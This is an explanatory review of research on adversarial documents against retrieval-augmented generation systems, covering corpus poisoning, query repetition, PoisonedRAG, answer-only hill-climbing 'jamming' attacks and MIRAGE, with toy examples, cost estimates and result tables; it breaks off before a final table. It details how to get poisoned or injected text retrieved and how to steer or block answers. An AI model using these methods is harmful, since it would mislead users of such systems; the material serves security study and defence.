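# Black-box optimisation of adversarial documents: what transfers between embedding models and language models

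## What is an adversarial document, and what does "black-box" mean here?

An adversarial document is a text written or altered to make an AI system that searches a document collection retrieve it, fail to retrieve it, or answer wrongly because of it. Such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look up documents relevant to a user's query and have a language model, here called the generator, write an answer from them. This lets the language model draw on material newer or more specialised than its training data. It also gives anyone who can add to the collection some influence over the answers, and many collections take in text from strangers, such as Wikipedia pages, Reddit threads, reviews, customer feedback and incoming email.

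An outsider who wants to exploit this may not know which models the system runs. Researchers study whether such an attacker can still build a working document by sending queries and observing the responses, and whether a document that works against one model also works against another. They call most of this work "black-box", but they use the term for attackers with very different powers.

### How a RAG system picks its documents

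Before any query arrives, an embedding model turns every document in the collection into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The query goes through the same model, or through a second one trained alongside it. The system scores each document's vector against the query's vector and puts the k highest-scoring documents into a prompt with the query. The generator writes its answer from that prompt. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) both set k to five in most of their experiments.

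Most systems score with one of two formulas. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$q \cdot d = q_1 d_1 + q_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count and the score lies between −1 and 1:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\| \, \|d\|}$$

Real embedding models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the query "When does the museum open?" has the vector (1, 0), and the collection holds three documents:

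| Document | Vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| History of the museum | (2.0, 2.0) | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Bus timetable | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.22 |

With k = 2, ranking by either formula retrieves the opening hours and the history, though in opposite order. Suppose an attacker adds a page with false opening hours, whose vector is (0.8, 0.4). Its cosine similarity is 0.89, which puts it in second place and pushes the history out of the prompt. Its dot product is only 0.8, so a system that ranks by dot product leaves it out. If the attacker finds a wording that triples the length of the vector to (2.4, 1.2), the dot product rises to 2.4 and the page comes first, while the cosine similarity stays at 0.89. An attacker can therefore also exploit vector length in a dot-product system. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif,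 2024) tested nine embedding models and found the dot-product ones more vulnerable.

The false page only has to score higher than the k-th best clean document, not the best one. Under cosine similarity, that means scoring above 0.71. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, call this threshold the corpus competition level. An attacker who cannot read the collection does not know the threshold, and can only make the page's similarity to the query as high as possible.

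### From corpus poisoning to the two-part document

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of attack on embedding-based search in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* and called it corpus poisoning. Earlier attacks had mostly made small edits to existing passages to shift their rank for one or a few queries. Zhong and colleagues inserted new passages and tested whether the search would return them for queries the attacker had never seen. They had access to the embedding model's weights, so they could use gradients to guide the attack. Starting from a random passage, they swapped tokens (words or pieces of words) over 5,000 steps to raise its average similarity to a set of training queries. Against Contriever, a widely studied embedding model, one 50-token passage reached the top 20 results for more than 75% of the test queries. Other models were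 more resistant, but with 500 passages the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every single-vector model they tested.

Most of those passages were incoherent strings of words. They could degrade search results but contained no answer for a language model to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore set two conditions for an attack on a complete RAG system. The retrieval condition requires the malicious text to be among the k documents fetched for the target question. The generation condition requires the language model to give the attacker's chosen answer when the malicious text is its only context, which makes that answer more likely when other documents are also present.

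The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question is as similar to it as a text can be, but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each document by joining two parts end to end, a retrieval part that gets the document retrieved and an answer part that changes the language model's answer. Chang and colleagues call these parts the "trigger fragment" and the "attack fragment". The embedding model encodes the whole document as one vector, so the retrieval part has to compensate for the answer part's effect on that vector.

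Zou and colleagues tested documents that lacked either the part that gets them retrieved or the part that sways the generator. For each question, drawn from the Natural Questions dataset, they inserted five texts into a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Copies of the question alone filled all five places in the prompt but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method produced it 1% of the time. Text tuned only to sway the generator never reached the prompt. Documents with both parts produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions.

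However, the answer part alone reached 69%, and it reached 100% on a second dataset, HotpotQA. A plausible false paragraph about a subject already resembles a question about that subject, so it may be retrieved without help. But when Chang and colleagues inserted an injected command into eleven collections without a retrieval part, no system retrieved it for any query. The importance of the retrieval part thus depends on the answer part's text. The 97% also comes from a set-up that favours the attacker, with five malicious texts competing for five places in the prompt. They took about 4.8 of those places on average, leaving almost nothing in the prompt that could contradict the false answer. Shafran and colleagues allow their attacker a single document, which leaves up to four clean ones in the prompt.

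Attackers may want different things from such a document:

- **Promotion.** Ben-Tov and Sharif study an attacker who wants a chosen message among the top results, much as in search-engine optimisation. The retrieval condition is enough.
- **Hiding.** Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, study the reverse case, where the attacker appends a few tokens to an existing document so that the search stops returning it. This takes permission to edit that document, as a Wikipedia contributor has.
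- **Steering.** The system gives an answer of the attacker's choosing, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments, or carries out an injected instruction, as in Chang and colleagues'.
- **Jamming.** The system declines a query it would otherwise answer. Shafran and colleagues, who named the attack, point out that language models often refuse anyway and that nobody can fact-check a refusal.

### What the attacker can see

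White-box access is the most extensive kind: attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate what changes of wording are likely to raise a score. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend assuming this access because many real systems run embedding models that anyone can download. With embedding access, attackers do not have the weights, but they can send text to the embedding model, usually through a commercial interface, and read the vector it returns. With answer-only access, they can ask the system questions and read its answers. With no access, they cannot inspect or query any part of the target, so they have to rely on general tricks or on a surrogate model that they control and use in the target's place.

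This order is rough, because the kinds of access concern different components. Chang and colleagues' attacker can read vectors but cannot test a document on the target's generator, and must know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Shafran and colleagues' attacker knows neither model but can put a draft into the live collection, ask the target question, read the answer, edit the draft and ask again. This works only if the system re-indexes its documents often. In intermediate cases, Sui, Yuan and colleagues exploit systems that display the passages behind an answer, and some attackers see the probabilities the generator assigns to its tokens, a setting the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) calls "gray-box".

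"Black-box" can refer to any of these types of access except white-box. Chang and colleagues use it for an attacker who can read vectors, while Shafran and colleagues use it for one who can read only answers. Zou and colleagues use it for one who can query neither the embedding model nor the generator. An early version of their paper, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), acknowledged that this stretched the term and said it was kept "for terminology consistency". In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) want to limit the term to attackers who can only insert documents and chat with the system. They classify attacks that use the retriever's scores as white-box, and regard open-source surrogates as "essentially an extension of white-box methods". By that definition, Chang and colleagues' attack would probably not be black-box. It also falls outside the definition in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, where a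 black-box retriever shows its ranked results but not its vectors.

None of these labels specifies whether the attacker knows what the user will ask. Shafran and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact query, arguing that some systems run standard questionnaires or a fixed set of phrasings. *ToxicRAG* (2026), whose attacker also knows the target questions, is unusually careful to describe its setting as black-box towards the system's components but "not as knowledge-free". *MIRAGE* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows neither the wording of the queries nor their topics. Li and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the query either, and uses a language model to predict likely queries from the document.

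| Work | Label used | What the attacker can see of the target | User's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | White-box | Weights of the embedding model | Three levels, from exact to almost unknown |
| Chang and colleagues | Black-box | Vectors from the embedding model | Known |
| Shafran and colleagues | Black-box | Answers | Known |
| Xi and colleagues | Black-box | Answers | Known |
| Zou and colleagues | Black-box (one of two settings) | Nothing | Known |
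| Li and colleagues | Complete black-box | Nothing | Unknown |

Knowledge of the query can matter as much as access to the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker the model's weights (white-box access) in every test and varied what the attacker knew about the queries. For a single known query, one passage ranked first every time on all nine models. For unseen queries about a known concept, such as Harry Potter, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the queries on six of the nine models. For unseen queries on any subject, even a hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of the queries on most models. A black-box attack that assumes the exact query may therefore be easier than a white-box attack that does not.

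### How researchers count success

Success at k is the share of queries for which at least one adversarial document appears among the first k results. In the museum example, under cosine similarity, the false page succeeds at k = 2 and fails at k = 1. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the measure "appeared@k", and Zhong and colleagues call it the top-k attack success rate. Chang and colleagues' "Recall@5" is the same measure, because they insert one document per query. Ben-Tov and Sharif usually set k to 10, Zhong and colleagues set it to 20, and Chang and colleagues set it to 5. The same attack looks better at k = 20 than at k = 5. When the attacker wants to hide a document, a low value means success.

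Attack success rate, without a k, usually means the share of queries for which the system's final answer is what the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the response. They also judged the responses by hand and found similar rates. With GPT-4 as the generator, for instance, the rate was 92% by hand and 97% by text matching.

Papers also differ in which queries they count. Chang and colleagues exclude queries for which the clean system already gives the target response, and Shafran and colleagues exclude queries that the clean system does not answer. Suppose a clean system answers 80 of 100 queries, and adding adversarial documents blocks 40 of those answers. The jamming rate is 50%. Including the 20 queries that the clean system did not answer would raise the rate to 60%, although the attack did not cause those 20 failures.

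Some attacks succeed only if the system retrieves the document and the document then changes the answer. The overall success rate is the product of the rates for these two steps. If the system retrieves the document for 90% of queries, and the document changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 45% of queries. The overall rate alone can't be used to tell which step failed. Changing the embedding model affects the retrieval rate, while changing the generator mainly affects how often a retrieved document changes the answer, so a useful transfer test reports the two rates separately.

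The choice of test queries also matters. A query-specific test uses the query the attacker built the document for, while a query-agnostic test uses queries the attacker has not seen, usually by optimising on one sample and measuring on another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) draws a similar line between attacks on fixed queries and attacks on a distribution of queries. A document built for one query may not be retrieved for others. Shafran and colleagues' jamming documents, which open with the target query, were among the five documents retrieved for that query more than 97% of the time, but were never retrieved for the other queries tested.

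Success on unseen queries is sometimes called transfer too. Zhong and colleagues built 50 passages from Natural Questions queries, and those passages succeeded against Contriever on 94.1% of the questions in a financial collection. The questions and documents were new, but the embedding model was the same.

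## How can a document be retrieved when the embedding model is unknown?

The simplest method is query repetition, which some papers call "Query+" or "stuffing". The attacker copies the expected query into the document. Any embedding model that is useful for search gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and no text is closer in meaning to a query than the query itself. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the system uses or send it test queries. Chang and colleagues trace the method to *Order-Disorder*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Kang and colleagues about attacks on neural ranking models.

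### Repeating the query

If a system uses one model for both queries and documents, an exact copy of the query has the same vector as the query, so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible. With the dot product, a document with a longer vector can score higher than the copy. In the museum example, the query's vector is (1, 0), so a copy scores 1.0, while the page on the museum's history has a longer vector and scores 2.0. The copy still comes second and enters the prompt at k = 2. Some systems use separate models for queries and documents, so the copy may get a somewhat different vector from the query. The two vectors should still be close, because developers train the models to match queries with relevant documents.

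The main difficulty is that the answer part also affects the document's vector. Suppose a model averaged the vectors of a document's words. The query has ten words with an average vector of (1, 0), and the attacker adds an answer part of thirty words to it. If the answer part is about something unrelated, with an average vector of (0, 1), the document's vector is (0.25, 0.75) and its cosine similarity to the query is 0.32. If the answer part is about the same subject as the query, with an average vector of (0.6, 0.8), the document's vector is (0.7, 0.6) and the similarity is 0.76. Real models are more complicated, since each word's vector depends on the words around it, but many pool token vectors in a similar way.

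Ben-Tov and Sharif measured this effect on real models. They used toxic statements as the message to promote and random search queries as targets. On MiniLM, a small and very popular embedding model, the statements alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 to the queries. Adding the query to the statement raised the average to 0.62, well short of the 1.0 the query would score alone.

The black-box variant of Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack avoids much of this problem, because its answer part is on the same subject as the question. The attacker asks a language model to write a text of about thirty words that would lead a reader to the chosen false answer. The attacker checks that a language model gives that answer when it reads the text, and asks for another version if it doesn't. The attacker then puts the question in front of the text. None of these steps involves the target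 system. According to Chang and colleagues, Zou and colleagues found that this worked about as well as their white-box variant, which uses the embedding model's gradients to write the retrieval part.

The full version of Chang and colleagues' paper repeats this attack with one document per question instead of five. With Contriever as the embedding model, the document reached the top five for 99% of the questions on Natural Questions, 97% on MS MARCO (a collection of web passages) and 100% on HotpotQA. The generator, Llama-2-7B, gave the attacker's answer for 58%, 61% and 64% of the questions, so most failures clearly happened after retrieval. Zou and colleagues' main experiments used a different generator, so the drop from their 97% can't be attributed to the smaller number of documents alone.

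### Why do the reported success rates differ?

Shafran and colleagues put the query at the start of the document and achieved retrieval rates above 97% on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with either GTR-base or Contriever as the embedding model. However, Chang and colleagues describe query repetition as giving "only modest gains" in their main experiments. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it succeeded for only about 20% of the queries.

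The number of retrieved documents can't explain the gap, because k was five in both studies. Query length explains part of it. ArguAna's queries are themselves arguments and average 193 words. Chang and colleagues compare methods at equal prefix lengths, up to 20 tokens, and do not say how they shortened queries longer than that. Twenty tokens can hold at most about a tenth of an average ArguAna query. The 20% figure therefore probably measures how well a fragment of a long query works, and is little evidence about repeating the whole query, as Zou and colleagues do. A short prefix can still work on ArguAna, since ten tokens chosen by Chang and colleagues' own method, a cross-entropy search, succeeded for 77.5% of its queries. In the other ten collections, queries average between 3 and 18 words, so most of them would fit within 20 tokens.

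The choice of collection can't be the whole explanation either. Chang and colleagues' eleven collections include Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and all three gave near-perfect retrieval when the same team repeated the PoisonedRAG attack. The answer part and the embedding model also changed between those experiments.

In the PoisonedRAG experiment, the answer part was a false text about the question's subject. Without the copied question in front, the system still retrieved this text for 56% of the questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA, so the copied question was needed only for the rest. In the main experiments, the answer part was a command to ignore all other information and reply "Yes". This command was unrelated to any of the queries, and no system retrieved it without a prefix.

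A test on the Enron email collection gives more direct evidence that the answer part matters. Chang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten questions that users might ask about the emails, and attached each question to several kinds of injected instruction. Retrieval was perfect in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, where the instruction was meant to make an email assistant spread the text to other people, retrieval fell to 56% with GPT-4o running the assistant and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The average similarity for this text was 0.70, against 0.73 to 0.78 for the others. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the instruction's low similarity to the question. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the user's request also differed between tasks and the assistants often reworded the question before searching.

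Shafran and colleagues encountered a similar case when they adapted AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts for getting around a language model's safety training, to write jamming documents. These documents started from existing handwritten prompts with the target query inserted, but the system failed to retrieve most of them until the query was also put at the front. Their usual documents were almost always retrieved with the same embedding model (GTR-base) and collection (Natural Questions).

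The success of query repetition also depends on the embedding model. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on nine models with the same collection, MS MARCO, and the same kind of message. It worked best on Contriever, where the document ranked in the top ten for 96% of queries, followed by Arctic with 90%. The figure was between 57% and 59% for three models (E5, GTR-T5 and a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO) and between 31% and 45% for the remaining four. The document ranked first much less often, for less than 15% of queries on five of the nine models. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that many earlier studies relied on Contriever and may therefore have made embedding models look more vulnerable than they usually are.

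| Study | Answer part | Position of the query | Embedding model | Collection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | Optimised jamming text | Start | GTR-base, Contriever | Natural Questions, MS MARCO | Over 97% at k = 5 |
| Chang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG set-up | False text on the subject | Start | Contriever | Natural Questions, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | 97–100% at k = 5 |
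| Chang and colleagues, main set-up | Unrelated command | Start, at most 20 tokens | GTE-ModernBERT | ArguAna | About 20% at k = 5 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Unrelated toxic statement | End | Nine models | MS MARCO | 31–96% at k = 10 |

Model choice doesn't explain one discrepancy. On MS MARCO with a GTR model, Shafran and colleagues' documents almost always reached the top five, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's reached the top ten for only 57% of queries. The query's position in the document might contribute, since one study put it first and the other put it last. The way Shafran and colleagues built the answer part of their documents probably also helped. They tested changes to the text on the complete RAG system and kept those that moved its answer towards a refusal. An unretrieved document can't change the answer, so this search tends to favour wordings that keep the document retrievable. Their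 97% figure was measured on documents that had already been through this search.

Query repetition is therefore close to reliable when the attacker knows a short query exactly and attaches text on the same subject. With unrelated text, it may work on nearly every query or on fewer than a third, depending on the embedding model, which the attacker can't identify.

### Competition from other documents

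Whether the system retrieves an adversarial document also depends on the corpus competition level, which is the score of the k-th best clean document. This level is high when the collection has many documents relevant to the query and low when it has few, in which case even a poor match may reach the prompt.

One might expect large collections to be much harder to attack. Chang and colleagues found no such pattern. The table shows how often their ten-token optimised prefix put an injected command among the top five in six of their eleven collections:

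| Collection | Documents | Success at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 74.0% |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100.0% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| ArguAna | 87,000 | 77.5% |
| NFCorpus | 36,000 | 100.0% |

The attack did worst on the largest collection, MS MARCO, but it did almost as badly on ArguAna, which has a hundredth as many documents. It almost always succeeded on FEVER and HotpotQA, which have more than five million documents each.

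Chang and colleagues then measured the similarity between each query and its fifth-ranked clean document, and compared the queries on which their attack succeeded with those on which it failed. On MS MARCO, this similarity was as high as 0.82 for the failures and averaged 0.75 for the successes. Other collections with failures often showed the same difference. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the similarity averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed.

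Part of this result follows from the definition. The system retrieves the adversarial document exactly when its score exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold must make failure more likely if the document's score stays the same. The experiment also shows that thresholds vary enough between queries to decide many of the outcomes, and that the number of documents in a collection is a poor guide to the threshold. Adding documents to a collection can never lower the threshold, which is the k-th best score, and raises it whenever the new documents are relevant enough. For a question about a museum's opening hours, ten more pages about the museum might raise the threshold, but five million documents on other subjects would not.

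Chang and colleagues measured this only for their optimised prefixes, but the same threshold applies to query repetition. A copied query can't be adjusted if it scores too low, so it is probably more sensitive to competition. The email test is consistent with this, since retrieval fell from 100% to about 60% as average similarity fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70. Shafran and colleagues' documents ranked first for 82% of queries on Natural Questions but only 50% on MS MARCO, though nearly all of them reached the top five on both. A system that retrieved only one document would have blocked many more of these attacks on MS MARCO.

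Competition levels are only comparable within one embedding model. On E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif found an average similarity of 0.69 between toxic statements and unrelated queries. On MiniLM, the average was lower than that even when the query was attached to the statement. A score of 0.7 may therefore be very good on one model and typical of unrelated text on another. An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model can't tell from a surrogate's raw score whether a document is likely to be retrieved.

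### When the attacker does not know the exact query

An adversarial document that contains a copy of the expected query is often still retrieved when a user words the same question differently. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write five paraphrases of each of 50 queries, and left the original query in the document. In 17 of the 18 combinations of generator and target refusal, the system retrieved the document for between 59% and 79% of the paraphrases. The paper gives 7% for the remaining combination, which is so far from the others that it may be a misprint. The part of the document meant to prevent an answer was less robust, and the documents jammed at most 16% of the paraphrased queries.

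Covering different questions about the same topic with one document is much harder, because the document must score well on each question, and a copy of one may not score well on the others. Suppose two questions about Harry Potter have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the competition level is 0.7 for both. A copy of the first question scores 1.0 on that question but only 0.28 on the second. A document with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.8 on both, so the system retrieves it for both.

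This vector points in the same direction as the average of the two query vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif show why the average is the natural target. For any set of n queries, a document's average dot product with the queries equals its dot product with their average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot d = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)\cdot d$$

An attacker with a sample of likely queries can therefore aim at a single point, but it is hard to find a text whose vector is near that point. Listing the sample queries one after another may not work, even though the resulting text is about all of them, because an embedding model doesn't have to place a list of questions at the average of their vectors. Including the attacker's message also moves the document's vector away from the target.

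Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on eight topics that recur in MS MARCO's search queries. For each topic, they gave the attacker half of the queries and kept the other half for testing. The attacker could insert up to ten passages, so they divided the known queries into one group per passage. With ten passages, stuffing each one with known queries failed on the held-out queries for every model except Contriever. Passages written with GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's white-box optimiser, did at least 1.4 times as well in every case. The known queries therefore contained enough information to reach many of the unseen ones, but repeating them used that information poorly.

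Stuffing did even worse when the queries could be about anything. The attacker had 25,000 sample queries, and the researchers tested the stuffed passages on about 7,000 others. The passages did not appear in the top hundred results.

### Inventing the missing queries

An attacker who has no real queries can try to invent some, as Li and colleagues' attacker does. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suggest that invented queries can replace the real sample in their topic test. *MIRAGE* uses invented queries in a complete attack, for an attacker who can insert one document and can't query any part of the target system.

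The attacker in *MIRAGE* starts from a genuine document, such as a news article or a medical guideline, and picks a fact in it to replace with a false one. Users might ask about this fact in many ways. The attack succeeds on a question q if the system retrieves the adversarial document d and then gives an answer that agrees with the false claim. The attacker's aim is to find the document that maximises

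$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q(f)}\left[\,R(q,d)\,G(q,d)\,\right]$$

Here Q(f) is the distribution of questions people might plausibly ask about the fact f. R is 1 if the system retrieves the document, and G is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim. Each is 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of plausible questions on which both steps succeed. A second version of the attack averages this share over several facts from the same document. In both versions, the attacker can't observe Q(f) and has to approximate it.

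The method has three stages:

1. **Query synthesis.** A program invents questions from the point of view of different kinds of users. It draws on Ellis's model of information-seeking behaviour, an account of how people look for information. In the museum example, a tourist might ask when the museum opens on Sunday, while a teacher might ask whether a class could visit before ten.
2. **Semantic anchoring.** The attacker works these questions into the text of the document so that it still reads naturally. This replaces the block of copied queries at the start, which *MIRAGE* criticises as easy to notice.
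3. **Revision.** The attacker tests the document on surrogate models and rewrites it over several rounds to improve both its rank and its persuasiveness. The technique for this is an adversarial version of Test-Time Preference Optimization.

The first two stages extend query repetition from one known query to a range of guessed ones. The third uses surrogate models, so it helps only if a document that does well on the attacker's models also does well on the target's. *MIRAGE* argues that this is likely, because the method produces readable text, which should work on many models. That is plausible, since embedding models are all meant to capture the meaning of ordinary language, whereas a string of odd tokens may exploit a peculiarity of one model. But readable text alone doesn't guarantee a high rank, as the failure of stuffing documents with ordinary search queries shows.

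*MIRAGE* tested its attack with three embedding models, three generators and three datasets of long, specialised documents: BioASQ for biomedicine, FinQA for finance, and TiEBe. It reports that the attack was more successful and stealthier than existing ones, and that it worked across different combinations of embedding model and generator. The researchers built this benchmark themselves because they considered datasets such as Natural Questions too simple, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those above.

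The attacker also knows something about the queries, even without a sample of real ones. The attacker decides which questions matter by choosing which fact to falsify, and the genuine document supplies the names and terms that those questions are likely to contain. This situation is much closer to Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic test than to their test on queries about anything, in which stuffing never worked.

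### Imitating the sources a system shows

Some RAG systems display the passages or links behind an answer so that users can check it. *The RAG Paradox* describes an attack that uses these disclosed sources as models for the adversarial document. *MIRAGE* classifies it as an attack that needs the exact query and some knowledge of the collection, but not gradients or the retriever's outputs through an interface.

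The disclosed passages help the attacker because they are documents the system has already retrieved for that query. They give an idea of the competition level without revealing any vectors. In the museum example, the page with the correct opening hours has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the query, and a new page has to score above 0.71 to be retrieved. An attacker who sees the correct page in the list of sources can write a similar page with different times. If the changed times move its vector only slightly, the false page will also score close to 0.95 and replace the museum's history in the prompt. The correct page will stay in the prompt, however, so the generator will receive both sets of opening hours and may still give the right ones.

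## How is a document optimised from a system's answers alone?

An attacker with answer-only access can change the document, ask the question again and compare the answers, but can't see how the document scores or ranks, or how close the generator came to giving a different answer. Shafran and colleagues showed that this access is enough to make a RAG system refuse a question it would otherwise answer. Their attacker inserts a single document, which consists of the target query followed by a 50-token answer part. The copied query gets the document retrieved, so the search only changes the answer part.

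### The hill climb

Hill climbing is a search method that tries small changes, keeps whichever one most improves a score, and repeats. Shafran and colleagues begin by choosing a target refusal. They tested three, which decline to answer because the documents lack information, because an answer might be harmful, or because it might be false or misleading. The answer part starts as 50 exclamation marks. Each round of the search then has four steps:

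1. The program picks one of the 50 positions at random.
2. It draws 32 replacement tokens for that position, which gives 32 candidate documents that each differ from the current one by a single token. Tokens that are common in ordinary text come up more often, but the program leaves out the hundred most common, mostly words like "the", because they almost never help.
3. It inserts each candidate into the collection in turn, asks the target query and records the answer.
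4. It keeps the candidate whose answer is most similar to the target refusal, or the current document if no candidate does better.

To measure similarity, the program turns the answer and the refusal into vectors with an auxiliary embedding model (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small) and takes their cosine similarity. If A_b is the system's answer when candidate b is in the collection, R is the target refusal and Ê is the auxiliary model, the program keeps the candidate

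$$b^* = \arg\max_{b \in \{0,\dots,32\}} \cos\big(\hat{E}(A_b), \hat{E}(R)\big)$$

where candidate 0 is the current document. Suppose the query is "When does the museum open?" and the target refusal blames a lack of information. With invented similarities, part of a round might look like this:

| Document | System's answer | Similarity to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Current | It opens at ten. | 0.20 |
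| Candidate 1 | It opens at ten. | 0.20 |
| Candidate 2 | It opens at nine. | 0.19 |
| Candidate 3 | It seems to open at ten, but the documents are unclear. | 0.35 |

The program keeps candidate 3, even though the system still answers the question. A score that recorded only whether the system refused would be zero for all four documents, so the program could not use it to choose between them.

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's embedding model, because the auxiliary model only compares the answer with the refusal, and the attacker has both texts. The target's embedding model affects the search only by determining whether the system retrieves a candidate. The attacker doesn't need to know the generator either, since the search uses its actual answers.

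Similarity to the target refusal is an imperfect measure of success. When Shafran and colleagues asked one system how many seasons of the series *Goliath* were on Amazon, it replied at length that the documents didn't say. This was a refusal, but its similarity to the target refusal was only 0.34, compared with 0.78 to the system's original answer. They therefore used the similarity score only to guide the search. To count successes, they asked GPT-4-Turbo whether each response answered the query, and also checked for the phrase "I don't know". GPT-4-Turbo agreed with human judgement in over 90% of about a hundred cases.

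The hill climb doesn't seem to be essential. It jammed 30% to 45% of 20 queries, depending on the target refusal. AutoDAN's genetic algorithm, with the same similarity score and the query placed in front, jammed 35% to 50%. The range was 35% to 55% when the genetic algorithm instead used the generator's token probabilities, which an attacker with answer-only access can't see. Each query accounts for five percentage points, so the differences are too small to favour any of the three.

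### What does the search cost?

With 32 new candidates per round and at most 1,000 rounds, a document can take up to 32,000 insertions and 32,000 queries. Most searches end much sooner, because the program stops when "I don't know" appears in an answer or when 100 rounds pass without a change to the document. The average search took 160 rounds, or about 5,100 insertions and 5,100 queries. A search that makes no progress uses 3,200 of each.

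With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a round took about eight seconds on two graphics processors, so an average search took about 21 minutes. But Shafran and colleagues ran the RAG system themselves. On someone else's system, an attacker has to wait for each candidate to be indexed before testing it. Inserting all 32 candidates from a round at once wouldn't help, because they all begin with the target query, so the system would retrieve several of them together. If the system re-indexed its collection every minute, an average search would take three and a half days. If it re-indexed every hour, an average search would take seven months, and a search that used all 32,000 insertions would take more than three and a half years.

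The method works only if the system indexes changes very quickly and lets the attacker edit a document thousands of times. The attacker must also know the exact query. Shafran and colleagues also assume that the system's generator, system prompt and number of retrieved documents rarely change. They leave open whether a document would still work if the collection changed after it was optimised.

An experiment by Shafran and colleagues suggests that a jamming document may work less well when the other documents in the prompt change. They optimised three documents separately for each query, then inserted more than one at a time. With Llama-2-7b as the generator, one document jammed 66% of queries, but two jammed 44%. The rate also fell by about half with Vicuna-7b and Mistral, although each document worked about equally well alone. Shafran and colleagues think the documents had conflicting effects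 on the generator. If so, a new clean document in the prompt might also interfere with a jamming document, although they did not test this.

### How often does jamming succeed?

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 queries from each of two datasets and left out those that the clean system didn't answer. The table gives the share of the remaining queries that their documents jammed, averaged over the three target refusals:

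| Generator | Natural Questions, GTR-base | Natural Questions, Contriever | MS MARCO, GTR-base | MS MARCO, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 68% | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| Llama-2-13b | 54% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 65% | 68% | 45% | 52% |
| Vicuna-7b | 45% | 49% | 41% | 49% |
| Vicuna-13b | 37% | 46% | 35% | 40% |
| Mistral-7b | 36% | 38% | 35% | 35% |

The choice of generator affects jamming most. Llama-2-7b was nearly twice as easy to jam as Mistral, while changing the embedding model never moved the average by more than nine points. The embedding model's small effect is unsurprising, since the copied query got almost every document retrieved with either model.

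On Natural Questions with GTR-base, the attack blocked almost the same percentage of answers with Llama-3.1 as with Llama-2-7b, but fewer answers in total. Without the attack, the system answered only 59 of the 100 queries with Llama-3.1, compared with 83 with Llama-2-7b, so the attack blocked about 38 answers with Llama-3.1 and about 56 with Llama-2-7b. The system prompt probably helped the attacker with every generator, because it told the model to use only the retrieved documents and to reply "I don't know" if they weren't sufficient.

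In tests on 50 queries from Natural Questions, optimisation raised the share of queries that the document jammed from 22–24% to 63% with Llama-2-7b, from 7–10% to 41% with Mistral and from 0% to 39% with Vicuna-7b. Before optimisation, the answer part of the document was only exclamation marks. The loss of a clean document from the prompt explains little of the jamming. When the researchers retrieved four clean documents instead of five and added nothing, the system stopped answering only 10%, 5% and 0% of the queries, respectively.

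Making the answer part longer didn't consistently help. The search changed about 6 tokens when the answer part had 10, about 11 when it had 50 and about 12 when it had 100. Most of the text in the longer documents was still exclamation marks when the search ended. Shafran and colleagues think this suggests that a better search could use more of the available tokens.

The search also jammed some queries when run directly against three proprietary models: three of 10 with GPT-4o-mini, one of 10 with GPT-4o and three of 10 with Gemini-1.5 Flash. It stopped if 50 rounds passed without progress. Larger models are therefore not immune, but ten queries per model are too few to compare them. Reusing documents optimised against the smaller generators takes much less effort, but it rarely worked.

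### Cheaper ways to cause a refusal

Shafran and colleagues compared their search with two methods that need no feedback from the target. One puts an explicit instruction in the document, telling the generator to ignore the other documents and give the target refusal. The other adapts PoisonedRAG by having an auxiliary model, GPT-4-Turbo, write an answer part meant to lead to the refusal instead of a false answer. All three methods put the query at the start of the document. With Contriever as the embedding model, the average jamming rates over the six generators were:

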